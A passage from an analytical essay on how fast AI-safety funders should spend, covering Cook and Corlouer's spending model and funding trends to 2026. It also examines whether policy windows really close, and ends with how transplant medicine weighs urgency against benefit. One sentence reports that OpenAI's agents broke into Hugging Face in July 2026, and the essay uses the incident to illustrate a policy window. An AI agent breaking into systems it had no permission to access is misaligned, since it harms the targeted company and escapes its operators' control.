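| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

In every case, about half of the spending went on research and half on influence. Cook and Corlouer put the actual rate at 3% at most. Open Philanthropy, for example, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, when it had about $17.8 billion. The rate was just under 3% if a sixth of that money was for AI, about 1% if half was, and 9% if a twentieth was. The claim that funders were spending too slowly therefore depended on a guess about how much of their money was meant for AI.

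They also calculated how much the best schedule improved on spending 4% a year for ever:

| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 38% | 39% | 12% |
| 2040 | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| 2050 | 12% | 12% | 2% |

These are proportional gains, so a 15% gain would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. In the model, a funder would need roughly a third more money to gain that much. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, Cook and Corlouer elsewhere give the gain as about 30%, double the figure in their table. With hard problems and long timelines, the best schedule was hardly better than spending 4% a year.

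The higher rates also assume that the funder knows which row and column apply to it. In November 2022 Cook replaced nearly all the single guesses with ranges. With this change, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are rough because he used few samples, but they are a better guide than 35% for a funder that is unsure about both timelines and difficulty. They are not far above the 4% in the original comparison.

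### Why a harder problem can mean spending less

A harder problem meant funders should spend faster if AGI was expected by 2030, but more slowly if it was expected later. The S-shaped curve explains most of this reversal. The first two columns below are Cook and Corlouer's inputs, and the other two are calculated from the formula for Q.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI arrived in 2022 | Steepness l | Gain from one more unit of preparedness | Units needed to reach 50% |
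|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 3.8 points | 5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 0.9 points | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 points | 64 |

In the hard case, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where extra preparation achieves very little. At the halfway point, the same amount of preparation would do six or seven times as much good. With decades to go, the funder can let its money grow and reach the steep part before AGI is likely to arrive. If AGI is eight years away, there isn't time for that, and saved money will probably go to waste.

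A richer funder can go straight to the steep part of the curve, so the best spending rate also rises with wealth. Ten times as much money would about double the chance of success, and a tenth as much would cut it by about 70%.

For an extremely hard problem, the best plan can be to save even when timelines are short. Cook and Corlouer found this in a case with a median arrival date of 2030, an initial 0.1% chance of success, a low discount rate, and research that could largely replace influence. The funder gives up on scenarios with early arrival and saves for those with late arrival, much as Delaney suggests pessimists should. With a median of 2050, the best plan can be to buy influence early if it is essential and quickly becoming more expensive.

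Nobody has measured the S-shaped curve. Under logarithmic returns, the first units of preparation do the most good, so a hard problem would not give funders this reason to wait. A funder that saves because safety is hard therefore assumes that a little preparation achieves almost nothing.

### Keeping money for the last months

Cook and Corlouer also allowed for a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder could spend 10% of its money in the last six months, the chance of success (again discounted) was 36% higher than with no alarm. If it could spend 20% over a full year, the chance was 56% higher.

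Cook and Corlouer found that an alarm raised the best rate of spending beforehand, even though the prospect of one seems a strong reason to hold a reserve. One likely reason is that money spent after the alarm achieves more when it can build on earlier research. In the model, doubling the amount of research done before the alarm makes research spending after it 23% more productive. However, Cook's note on the November version suggests that leaving the alarm out would raise the best rate.

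The size of the gains is also doubtful. Cook expected late research money to do much less good, so he lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. One commenter, apparently Trammell, pointed out that the effect depends on the units. For spending of $100 million, the change lowers the result from 4.0 to 1.3 if the money is measured in millions, as intended, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 if it is measured in billions. Cook replied that the main results assume no late spending and that he had used millions, so the effect was at least in the right direction. But the 36% and 56% figures do depend on late spending, and using a different currency would change them.

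### Other objections to the model

The same commenter thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but judged its mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. He also thought that a funder with only part of the budget is in a game with the others, as in Trammell's work on patient philanthropy, and should consider how they will respond. Cook thought treating AI safety funders as one big funder was a fair approximation because they share a goal.

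Another reader felt that spending so much faster would clearly be a terrible idea, and tried to work out which assumption was wrong. The model assumes that each extra dollar does some good, however small, but funders may run out of projects worth supporting, and lavish spending could damage a movement's reputation. This objection is most serious for high spending rates, such as 35%.

Cook and Corlouer consider the treatment of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If universities and companies will do most of the research anyway, how fast the funder spends hardly matters. The funder in the model also cannot delay AGI, however much influence it buys.

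The roughly 40 inputs are also weak. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more".

A second model by Cook and Corlouer replaces money with general capacity, such as people, skills and trust, which grows by 40% a year at first. Under this model, a funder expecting AGI in 2040 or 2050 should use up only about 3% of its capacity a year on immediate safety work, and one expecting it in 2030 should use 5–10%. Use is heaviest after the most likely year of arrival, because capacity grows faster than the chance of arrival falls. One reader wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. The late peak is about as implausible as Dickens's similar advice to recruit until 2050.

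### What better timelines are worth

Because the best spending rate depends so much on timelines, a funder might pay for better forecasts before deciding how fast to spend. Cook (2022) estimated the value of better forecasts in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He compared short timelines, with a median of 2027, to the Metaculus forecast at the time, with a median of 2039.

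A funder that went from being nearly certain of the later date to being nearly certain of the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, raised its chance of success by 40%. Changing in the other direction raised it by 20%. Both figures apply only if the new belief is right. Cook was less confident in them than in his earlier results on spending.

If studying timelines completely changes a group's mind, the gains can justify a long study. If AGI is five years away and a better plan makes each remaining year 40% more productive, the group could spend up to 1.4 years studying only timelines and still get more done overall. With seventeen years and a gain of 20%, it could spend up to 2.8 years. But most studies won't change a group's mind completely. If a study has a one in ten chance of doing so, the expected gain is at most about 4%.

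Smaller changes in confidence matter much less, and moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timelines, or back, barely changed the best schedule. A funder with a wide distribution like Ord's therefore has little reason to revise its budget after every new forecast. A funder that is nearly certain of an early or late date has more to gain from checking that view.

### What funders have done since

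Funders now spend much faster than in 2022. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

This happened faster than Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

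Other funders are speeding up too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives these estimates for AI safety, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |

With the smaller funders, the total rises from about $550 million to $1.8 billion. Some grants appear twice, and several figures are guesses. Longview's, for example, assumes the second half of the year will match the first.

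Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for its pace. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, though they think most of their work is worth doing even if it doesn't. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready for them. Coefficient Giving argues that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years" because groups need time to hire and plan. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* has a different emphasis and suggests that funders focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives around 2035.

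Short AI timelines can't be the whole explanation. GiveWell (2026), which recommends charities mainly in global health, reports that Coefficient Giving has raised its near-term commitment there to $1 billion as well. Berger says Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, which provides most of the money, is eager to give faster.

It is hard to say what share of capital this represents. $1 billion a year would be 34% of the sixth of Open Philanthropy's 2021 assets that Cook and Corlouer counted, which is near the top of their range, but under 6% of all those assets. Grantees will also not spend all the money in the year Coefficient Giving commits it. Redwood Research's latest grant, of more than $70 million, covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three.

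### Money from AI companies' shares

The expected wave of philanthropy comes from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. In May, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Ransohoff estimated new charitable assets from OpenAI and Anthropic together at $370 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

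That left about $150 billion for Anthropic's donors, which now looks low. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and, KSL reports, plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares are worth $75 billion at the IPO price, and its founders have pledged another $112 billion, though share prices can fall.

How fast donors will spend is even less certain. Ransohoff assumed about 10% of assets a year. Berger called this "not a crazy assumption" in a public discussion in July, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that even during earlier waves of philanthropy the rich gave away only 1–1.5% a year. Bridgespan (2026) finds that American households with at least $500 million give a steady 1.2% of their assets.

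Spending 1.2% of $370 billion is about $4.4 billion a year, and spending 10% is $37 billion. If a tenth of that spending went to AI safety, the field would gain between $0.4 billion and $3.7 billion a year, compared with the $1.8 billion expected in 2026.

Reich worries that much of the money will sit in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors tax relief immediately but have no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that industry reports put the payout rate at 15–20%, but noted that the reports don't show how many individual accounts pay out nothing.

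Reich also thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier donors if they expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years, since there would then be little left for their savings to fund.

New donors also change how fast existing funders should spend. In Cook and Corlouer's model, future money comes only from today's savings, so spending now leaves less for later. But suppose a funder has $2 billion to spend over two years. If no one else is giving, it should spend roughly half each year. If other donors will give $4 billion in the second year regardless, it should spend all $2 billion in the first. Cook and Corlouer tried adding outside donors to their model and doubted that this would change their advice much, but they did not expect donations this large.

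### Whether grantees can use the money

*The Absorption Problem*, a post on EA Forum, argues that most charities can't credibly claim they could quickly put much more money to good use. It also casts doubt on an estimate that new donors will give $50 billion a year. The post is about charities in general, but AI safety has a similar limit.

AI safety funding is mostly short of people to choose grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new member of Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. If the post stays empty, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

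One commenter found this hard to believe and named five established groups that could each use another $10 million. The post's author, who works at Coefficient Giving, answered that such groups may want other donors, may have uses for the money that fall below the funder's standard, or may be waiting for staff to review them. Faster decisions would fix the review delay, but if the remaining projects fall below the standard, funders who decide faster will only be funding worse work.

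Coefficient Giving has already removed some of the delay. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff time is still the main limit, though, and the funder continues to turn down good proposals. Its rising grant totals show that money can move faster, but it is too early to know how much good the extra grants will do.

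The Coefficient Giving letter describes a choice between expanding existing groups and creating new ones. New groups need extra staff time, but this may be worthwhile because they could use much more money later. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time. Most small grants won't turn out like that, but there would be less to fund today if some of them hadn't been made.

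If grantees can grow only so fast, spending now also raises the limit on later spending. Suppose a field can at most double its useful spending each year. If it uses $1.8 billion in 2026, it can use up to $7.2 billion in 2028, compared with only $2.2 billion if it had stayed at $550 million in 2026, however much the new donors offered. Funders therefore have a reason to fund growth before the new donors' money arrives, even if they don't expect AI soon.

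### Which of the 2022 inputs no longer hold

Cook and Corlouer's starting budget of $4 billion was out of date within weeks. They based it on about 15% of the effective altruism community's $32.3 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried accounted for $17 billion of that total, and FTX, the company he founded, collapsed in November 2022. Without his money, the same method gives about $2.3 billion, and growth since 2015 falls to about 6% a year, compared with the 20% they used as their starting rate. In the model, less money and slower growth both lower the best spending rate. But when they tried growth of only 5%, the best rate was still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

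The dates have changed in the other direction. A median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022, so the nearest equivalent today is 2034. Ord's median of 2038 is twelve years away, between the short and medium cases. The AI Futures Project expects AGI far sooner than any of the cases, while the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would still fall between the medium and long ones.

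Funders used to spend at most 3% of the money they had set aside for AI. They now spend a larger share, unless the amount set aside has grown enormously. The claim that funders should spend more than they do was about 2022, and neither that claim nor the range of 5–35% necessarily applies in 2026.

The model also has no limit on how quickly grantees can grow, and it keeps the returns to spending constant. Changing either would require new equations. Cook and Corlouer expected returns to improve as grant-makers started new projects, and AI research agents may now make some safety work much cheaper. Anyone can run their notebook with a new budget and new timelines, but they would have to add outside donors and a limit on hiring before using it for a decision today.

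## Whether windows are really closing, and whether people overweight urgency

The case for acting quickly often depends on an estimate that an opportunity is about to disappear. That estimate may be wrong, because political opportunities are hard to predict. People may also give a deadline more weight than it deserves, even when they know exactly when it falls.

### Experiments on urgent tasks

Meng Zhu, a consumer behaviour researcher at Johns Hopkins University, noticed that she kept answering emails while putting off seeing her doctor. She and her colleagues Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee ran experiments on this habit and published them as *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018).

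Press Herald describes the first experiment, in which 124 people chose between two tasks, both writing product reviews. One task earned them three chocolates and the other five. One group saw only the rewards. Another group also learned that they had 10 minutes to finish the three-chocolate task and 24 hours to finish the other, and 31% of them chose three chocolates. Without the deadlines, 13% did, according to *The Urgency Effect & 3 Ways To Beat It*, an article by Acuity Training, a company that runs management courses.

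The short deadline was no reason to accept less, because the work took only three minutes and anyone could have finished either task in time (Government Executive, 2018). Some people still took a $20 gift card when they could have had a $25 one. *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024) describes a version in which many people chose 12 cents over 16.

*People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) summarises all five experiments. The effect was stronger in people who generally felt busy, and weaker when the experimenters reminded people of the rewards just before they chose. According to Zhu, the effect occurs because a short deadline draws attention to the time available and away from the payoff.

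The effect is modest, since most people with a deadline still chose the better task. Its size is also uncertain: if the 124 people were split about evenly between the groups, the true difference could plausibly be from 4 to 32 percentage points. The deadlines were irrelevant by design, so the experiments suggest that some people respond to deadlines even when they have no reason to. This is different from overreacting to a real deadline, such as the close of a consultation.

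An independent replication would help. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research* lists replication attempts for 38 studies from the journal that published Zhu's experiments, but none for hers. It labels 24 as failed, 7 as mixed and 7 as successful. One of the failures is for an earlier paper on scarcity and creativity by Ravi Mehta and Zhu. Researchers may prefer to retest findings they already doubt, so the journal's other papers could be more reliable than these results suggest, but a single paper from it is weak evidence.

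Wu found the opposite mistake in experiments for a master's thesis. Participants tried to earn as many points as possible in a game where each task had a deadline and a point value. Those who planned the whole order in advance came close to the best possible score. Those who didn't plan ahead gave too much weight to points and too little to deadlines, and scored worse. The same thing happened in a second experiment when the tasks varied in length. The more the urgent tasks and the valuable tasks differed, the more people favoured the valuable ones.

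The two sets of results are compatible. Wu's participants worked with visible point values and lost points when they missed a deadline, and Zhu's participants also did better when the rewards were fresh in their minds. People may therefore overweight urgency when the benefits are vague and underweight it when the benefits are clear. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two conditions directly. None of this work involved funders or researchers choosing between projects that take years.

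Distant deadlines can also mislead people. In a separate paper, also summarised by Ercolano, Zhu and other co-authors found that people judged a task to be harder when its deadline was further away, even if the date had nothing to do with the difficulty. People then committed more time and money to the task, and Zhu's team suggests that they may also procrastinate or give up. Experience with the task reduced the effect. An AI safety project due in 2035 could therefore look harder than an identical one due in 2028.

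### When the urgent task always comes first

A team can also neglect its most valuable work without any bias. Suppose a new task appears each year for five years, worth 20 and with a 70% chance of closing within the year. The team also has a large task worth 100, which loses 5 for each year of delay. It can do one task a year.

Postponing the small task would lose 14 and postponing the large one would lose 5, so the rule for ordering two projects puts the small task first. The comparison has the same result every later year.

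| Plan | Total over five years |
|---|---|
| The new small task every year | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| The large task in the first year, then small ones | 100 + 4 × 20 = 180 |
| Small tasks for four years, then the large one | 4 × 20 + 80 = 160 |

Each yearly comparison is correct in itself, but it assumes that the team will do the large task later, which never happens. Whenever the team does the large task, it gives up one small task worth 20, so postponing the large task doesn't reduce the loss. The first plan would still be worse even if the team got an extra sixth year, because the large task would be worth only 75 by then, for a total of 175.

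If urgent tasks turn up at random, the right plan depends on how often they do. With these values, and if the work continues indefinitely, the team can leave the large task for a quiet year as long as urgent tasks appear in fewer than about 72% of years. Above that rate, the average wait is too long.

Many urgent tasks are also small, which may add to their appeal. In *The psychology of task management*, Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020) describe a "smaller tasks trap", in which people do smaller tasks first even when that is less efficient. An advocacy group could spend years this way, answering consultations and journalists' questions. Zhu and other researchers recommend setting aside time for important work in advance. In the example, reserving a year for the large task matters much more than which year it is, since doing that task last still gives 160.

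### One list of closing windows

Anyone weighing a deadline against more valuable work needs to know how real the deadline is. EA Crux Project's *Intervention Timing Windows*, a page of the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, estimates the chance that each of four windows in AI governance will close:

| Window | Chance of closing | Closing rate per year | What that rate implies from January 2026 |
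|---|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | 70% by 2027 | 20–25% | 36–44% |
| International coordination | 60% by 2028 | 15–20% | 39–49% |
| Laboratory safety culture | 80% by 2026 | 25–35% | 25–35% |
| Regulatory precedent | 75% by 2027 | 20–30% | 36–51% |

(Compute governance means using control over the chips that train AI to influence how people develop it. The last column is calculated from the yearly rates, up to the end of the year given.)

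EA Crux Project recommends that, within two years, organisations move 20–30% of their resources from work that can wait to work that can't. It also recommends tripling funding for compute governance.

The EA Crux Project's probabilities are claims to test rather than evidence. The page names no author and contains no survey, model or calculation that produces them. The project says it drew on the work of several policy institutes, but it doesn't connect any estimate to their findings. Its 90% confidence intervals, such as 55–85% for compute governance, make the numbers look more rigorous than they are.

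The chances of closing also don't match the yearly rates for decisions made in 2026, though they roughly match if one counts from 2023 or 2024. The page covers events up to December 2025, and a window still open then had already been through some of the time in which it could have closed. A group planning its work for 2026 should therefore have used something like the lower figures in the last column.

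The advice to move 20–30% of resources can't follow from these numbers, because they don't include the value of the work. EA Crux Project describes the loss from missing each window only as "High", "Very High" or "Extreme". It gives technical research a closing rate of 1–3% a year, so a year's delay would lose more in compute governance than in technical research, even if compute governance were only about a tenth as valuable. That might settle which to do first, but not how many people should switch, since each person who switches leaves other work undone.

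Some of the evidence that windows are closing is irrelevant. EA Crux Project treats forecasts of fast growth in the market for AI governance products as a sign that institutions see the windows closing, but that growth could just as easily reflect companies preparing for rules that already exist. EA Crux Project also gives closing windows top priority "regardless of crowdedness", although the hundredth response to a consultation usually adds much less than the tenth.

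The page acknowledges that real windows close gradually, that new ones may open unexpectedly, and that not everyone is suited to urgent work. The 2026 record suggests that the possibility of new windows is the most important of these limits.

### What happened in California, New York and Europe

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for severe dangers, keep the ability to shut them down and hire outside auditors. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters could reasonably have concluded that they had missed their chance.

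Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The veto helped reopen the window, because Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener drew on their report.

The second law was weaker and did not require outside audits. The delay therefore lost a year and some of the original bill's content. But audits have since returned to the agenda.

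Other states could still act after California. New York finalized its RAISE Act in 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York did this after President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. EA Crux Project estimates that the order alone closed 10–15% of the window for setting regulatory precedents.

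European Union lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, whose dates had seemed much firmer. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and EA Crux Project expected that date to close another 15–20% of the window. A law that took effect six days before that date moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

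People who want to influence the technical standards behind those duties now have at least another 16 months for some systems. The postponement also delays the protection the duties were meant to provide. A group that had dropped valuable research to meet the August date would have hurried more than it needed to, though it couldn't have counted on the extra time when it started.

EA Crux Project placed Britain's window for setting a precedent in legislation in 2024–2025. In September 2026, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* listed no bill on the most advanced AI, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. No precedent had been set, so it was still possible to shape the first law after the window was supposed to have closed.

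### Talks with China and control of chips

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI governance in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint declaration. In November they agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. By July 2025 they were publishing competing AI strategies, and EA Crux Project expected dialogue to be "likely impossible" by 2028.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The forecast could still turn out right, since there are two years left and the talks may collapse and aren't an agreement on rules. A few days after the announcement, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. But a group that had disbanded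 its China experts in 2025 because it thought the window was closing would have been badly placed a year later.

Compute governance has several windows, which close for different reasons. EA Crux Project warns that early export controls could set precedents that are hard to change, but its own timeline shows the opposite. The United States introduced controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and changed its policy in October 2023, December 2024, January 2025, May 2025 and August 2025.

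China's progress in making its own chips is a much better reason for urgency. Export controls work only while China needs foreign chips, and no later American government can restore that dependence by passing a law. Safety features built into the chips, by contrast, must be added to each generation before its design is final, but features that miss one generation can be added to the next.

The evidence on company culture is also mixed. EA Crux Project considers the window at OpenAI "largely closed", partly because about half of its AGI safety staff left in 2024. That shows a decline, but not that it is permanent. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, matching a commitment from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Company policies can evidently change in either direction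 within a year, so the new promises may not last either.

### Why political windows reopen

The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term "policy window" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book based largely on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He wanted to know why governments suddenly act on a subject after ignoring it for years.

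Kingdon describes three processes, or "streams", that run mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a new statistic. In the second, specialists develop and revise proposals, sometimes for many years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, including elections, changes of staff and the public mood. A window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. Someone then has to connect the problem to a proposal that politicians will accept. Kingdon calls the people who do this *policy entrepreneurs*.

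Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal, while others open after unplanned events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios and Reuters reported that by mid-September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. In Kingdon's terms, the attack turned a condition that specialists had described for years into a problem that politicians had to discuss. Some of the attention would have come anyway, since the Federal Trade Commission had begun examining AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios.

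A window can close because the event that opened it leaves the news, a sympathetic official leaves office, supporters fail to get a decision and stop trying, or no workable proposal is ready. It can also close because politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord could persuade Congress that no law is needed, or it could become the model for one.

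Most of these causes leave the underlying problem in place, so a closed political window may reopen when another incident or election puts the problem back on the agenda. An intervention that depends on a physical fact, such as who can make advanced chips, can't be revived this way once that fact changes.

Kingdon's account explains past decisions better than it predicts new ones. It can't be used to predict when the next window will open, and he warned that a missed one might not return for a long time. President Clinton's health insurance plan failed in 1994, and Congress didn't pass a reform on a similar scale until 2010. If transformative AI has a 9% chance of arriving each year, a window that reopens after one year, as in California, has a 91% chance of reopening before transformative AI arrives, but the chance falls to about 22% for a window that takes sixteen years.

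### Questions to ask about a window

Before treating an intervention as urgent, a team should ask what would close the window and how likely that is within the period of delay. It should also ask whether the window would reopen in time, who else will act, and whether haste would do harm. The answers can be combined into a rough estimate of the loss from delay:

loss = V × (1 − o) × [c × (1 − r × s) − h]

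- V is the value of the intervention if the team does it well.
- o is the share of that value that others would provide anyway.
- c is the closing probability.
- r is the chance that a closed window reopens in time.
- s is the share of the value still available if it does.
- h is the share lost by acting now instead of preparing properly.

Project A, from the earlier two-project example, was worth 60 and had a loss from delay of 42. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that its window reopens in time with 60% of the value available, others would provide a third of the benefit, and haste would lose a tenth. The loss is then

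60 × 2/3 × [0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) − 0.1] = 15.6

Project A should still come before project B, which loses 5, but not before a project that loses 20. Most of these inputs will be guesses, but writing them down at least shows when someone has assumed that a closed window never reopens.

The cause of closure is usually easier to establish than the probability, and it often suggests the answer about reopening:

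| Opportunity | What could close it | Whether it could reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting on a draft rule | The published deadline | Only if the regulator revises the rule |
| Safety features in one generation of chips | A final design | Yes, in the next generation |
| Export controls on chips | China makes enough advanced chips itself | Probably not |
| State AI laws | A federal law that overrides them | Only if Congress or the courts remove it |
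| US–China talks | A political crisis | Yes, as in 2026 |

If nobody can name what would close a window, the claim that it is closing may just reflect a feeling that everything is moving fast. A claim about a broad field, such as international coordination, is also too vague, because one window in that field may be closing while another is opening.

The number of other groups working on an opportunity matters most when it is well publicised. A hundred organisations may respond to a prominent bill while nobody reads the technical standard that determines what the law requires in practice. Working on the standard may then be a better use of a month, even if the window to influence it closes later.

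Haste can do the most damage when a decision is hard to reverse, which is also when acting early has the most value. EA Crux Project raises the concern that bad early rules will become politically impossible to change. If that is true, a team that rushes out a poor rule won't be able to fix it later. In the formula, h would then be larger than 1, and the team should wait even if the window is certain to close.

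A rushed rule may also fail to last. In January 2025, in its final week in office, the Biden administration published a broad framework for controlling exports of AI chips and models. The deadline was real, but the Trump administration rescinded the framework four months later. Officials who expect a change of government may achieve more with a smaller measure that the other party would keep.

### Missing a window that is real

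The opposite mistake is to assume that every window will reopen because some have. California's experience is well known partly because supporters got a second chance. Proposals that never returned are much less visible, so famous cases probably make reopening look more common than it is.

Even when a rule can be changed later, its effects may not be reversible. The American export controls of October 2022 allowed Nvidia to design chips for China that stayed just within the limits. The government closed that gap a year later, but it couldn't recall the chips that Nvidia had sold in the meantime. Correcting the limits in 2022 was therefore urgent, even though the government could still change the rule later.

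A federal law that overrides state AI laws is another serious possibility. It would close the window in every state at once, so a group couldn't protect itself by working in several of them. Such a law may not pass. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. But EA Crux Project expects federal AI legislation around the middle of 2027 and thinks it could set the framework for a decade. On the shorter timelines, a mistake that lasts ten years is effectively permanent.

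Whether it is worse to act on a false warning or ignore a true one depends on whether the larger project will still get done. Suppose the team doubts a warning that project A's window has a 70% chance of closing. Doing A first loses 5 because it delays B, the larger project. Waiting loses 42 if the warning is correct and nothing if the window was never in danger. If the team will do both projects anyway, it should act even if the warning has only a 12% chance of being right. But if urgent work keeps displacing the larger project, as in the five-year example, responding to every warning loses 80, and the team should require much stronger evidence before acting.

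Preparation reduces the harm from both errors. Proposals have to exist before a window opens, and Kingdon found that specialists had often worked on successful ones for years. A group that spends one month a year (about 8% of its time) keeping draft legislation up to date can respond within days to an incident or a change of government, and it doesn't have to abandon its research whenever someone predicts one.

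## How transplant medicine, conservation and climate policy weigh urgency against benefit

Like AI safety groups, people in transplant medicine, conservation and climate policy have to choose between urgent work and more valuable work. Transplant services decide whether a donated organ should go to the patient closest to death or the one who would gain most from it. Conservation agencies choose between species about to die out and species cheaper to save. Governments that want to cut emissions decide how early to begin slow, expensive measures. People in all three fields have turned their answers into formulas, and the medical ones can be checked against years of results.

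### Livers for the sickest patients

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, ranks patients by urgency alone. Doctors first described it in 2000 as a way to predict three-month survival after a particular liver procedure, and the United States began allocating livers with it in 2002, according to *The Impact of the MELD Score on Liver Transplant Allocation and Results*. The original score combines three blood tests:

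MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin, a waste product, builds up when the liver doesn't clear it, and the INR rises when blood clots slowly. A patient with a creatinine of 2, a bilirubin of 10 (both in mg/dl) and an INR of 2 scores about 30. The formula does not account for how long the patient would live with a new liver.

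The early results were good. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that mortality among patients waiting for a liver in Eurotransplant, which shares organs between several European countries, fell from 20% in 2002–2005 to 10% in 2007. *The Impact of the Introduction of MELD* cites findings that waiting-list mortality in the United States fell by 3.5% and that early survival after transplants stayed the same, even though the recipients were sicker.

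Germany's later experience was worse. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports that the average score at which a patient received a liver rose from 25 to 34, although survival after a transplant is lower for scores above 30. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that five-year survival at one German centre fell from 79.9% for transplants in 2005 to 60.3% for those in 2012. It found no significant fall in waiting-list deaths to offset this.

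Germany's worsening organ shortage was a cause alongside MELD, but a shortage does more damage under an urgency rule. When livers are scarce, patients have to become very ill before they reach the front of the queue, and by then a new liver helps them less. An organisation that always works on whatever has the nearest deadline has a similar problem, since it ends up doing everything at the last minute.

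### Lungs by urgency and benefit

Until 2005, the United States gave lungs mainly to whoever had waited longest, and nearly 30% of patients died before a transplant, according to *Lung Transplantation in a New Era in the Field of Cystic Fibrosis*. A federal rule published in 1998 required the national transplant network to rely less on waiting time and more on medical urgency. The committee that redesigned the system worried that an urgency-only rule, like the one for livers, would send lungs to people who would soon die anyway. It designed the Lung Allocation Score instead, which Egan, Murray and colleagues (2006) describe in *Development of the New Lung Allocation System in the United States*.

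The score uses two predictions. W is the number of days a patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, and P is the number of days they can expect to live during the first year after one.

- transplant benefit = P − W
- raw score = (P − W) − W = P − 2W
- final score = 100 × (raw score + 730) / 1,095

The raw score subtracts W twice, once to calculate the benefit and once more for urgency. The last step only converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. Here are two hypothetical patients:

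| | Patient X | Patient Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days without a transplant (W) | 60 | 150 |
| Expected days with a transplant (P) | 240 | 340 |
| Benefit | 180 | 190 |
| Raw score | 120 | 40 |
| Final score | 77.6 | 70.3 |

Patient Y would gain slightly more, but patient X is much closer to death and gets the lungs. If X could expect to live only 150 days after the transplant, X's score would fall to 69.4 and Y would go first. X stays ahead only if that expected survival is above 160 days. Ranking by benefit alone would raise the threshold to 250 days, while ranking by urgency alone would put X first however little the transplant helped.

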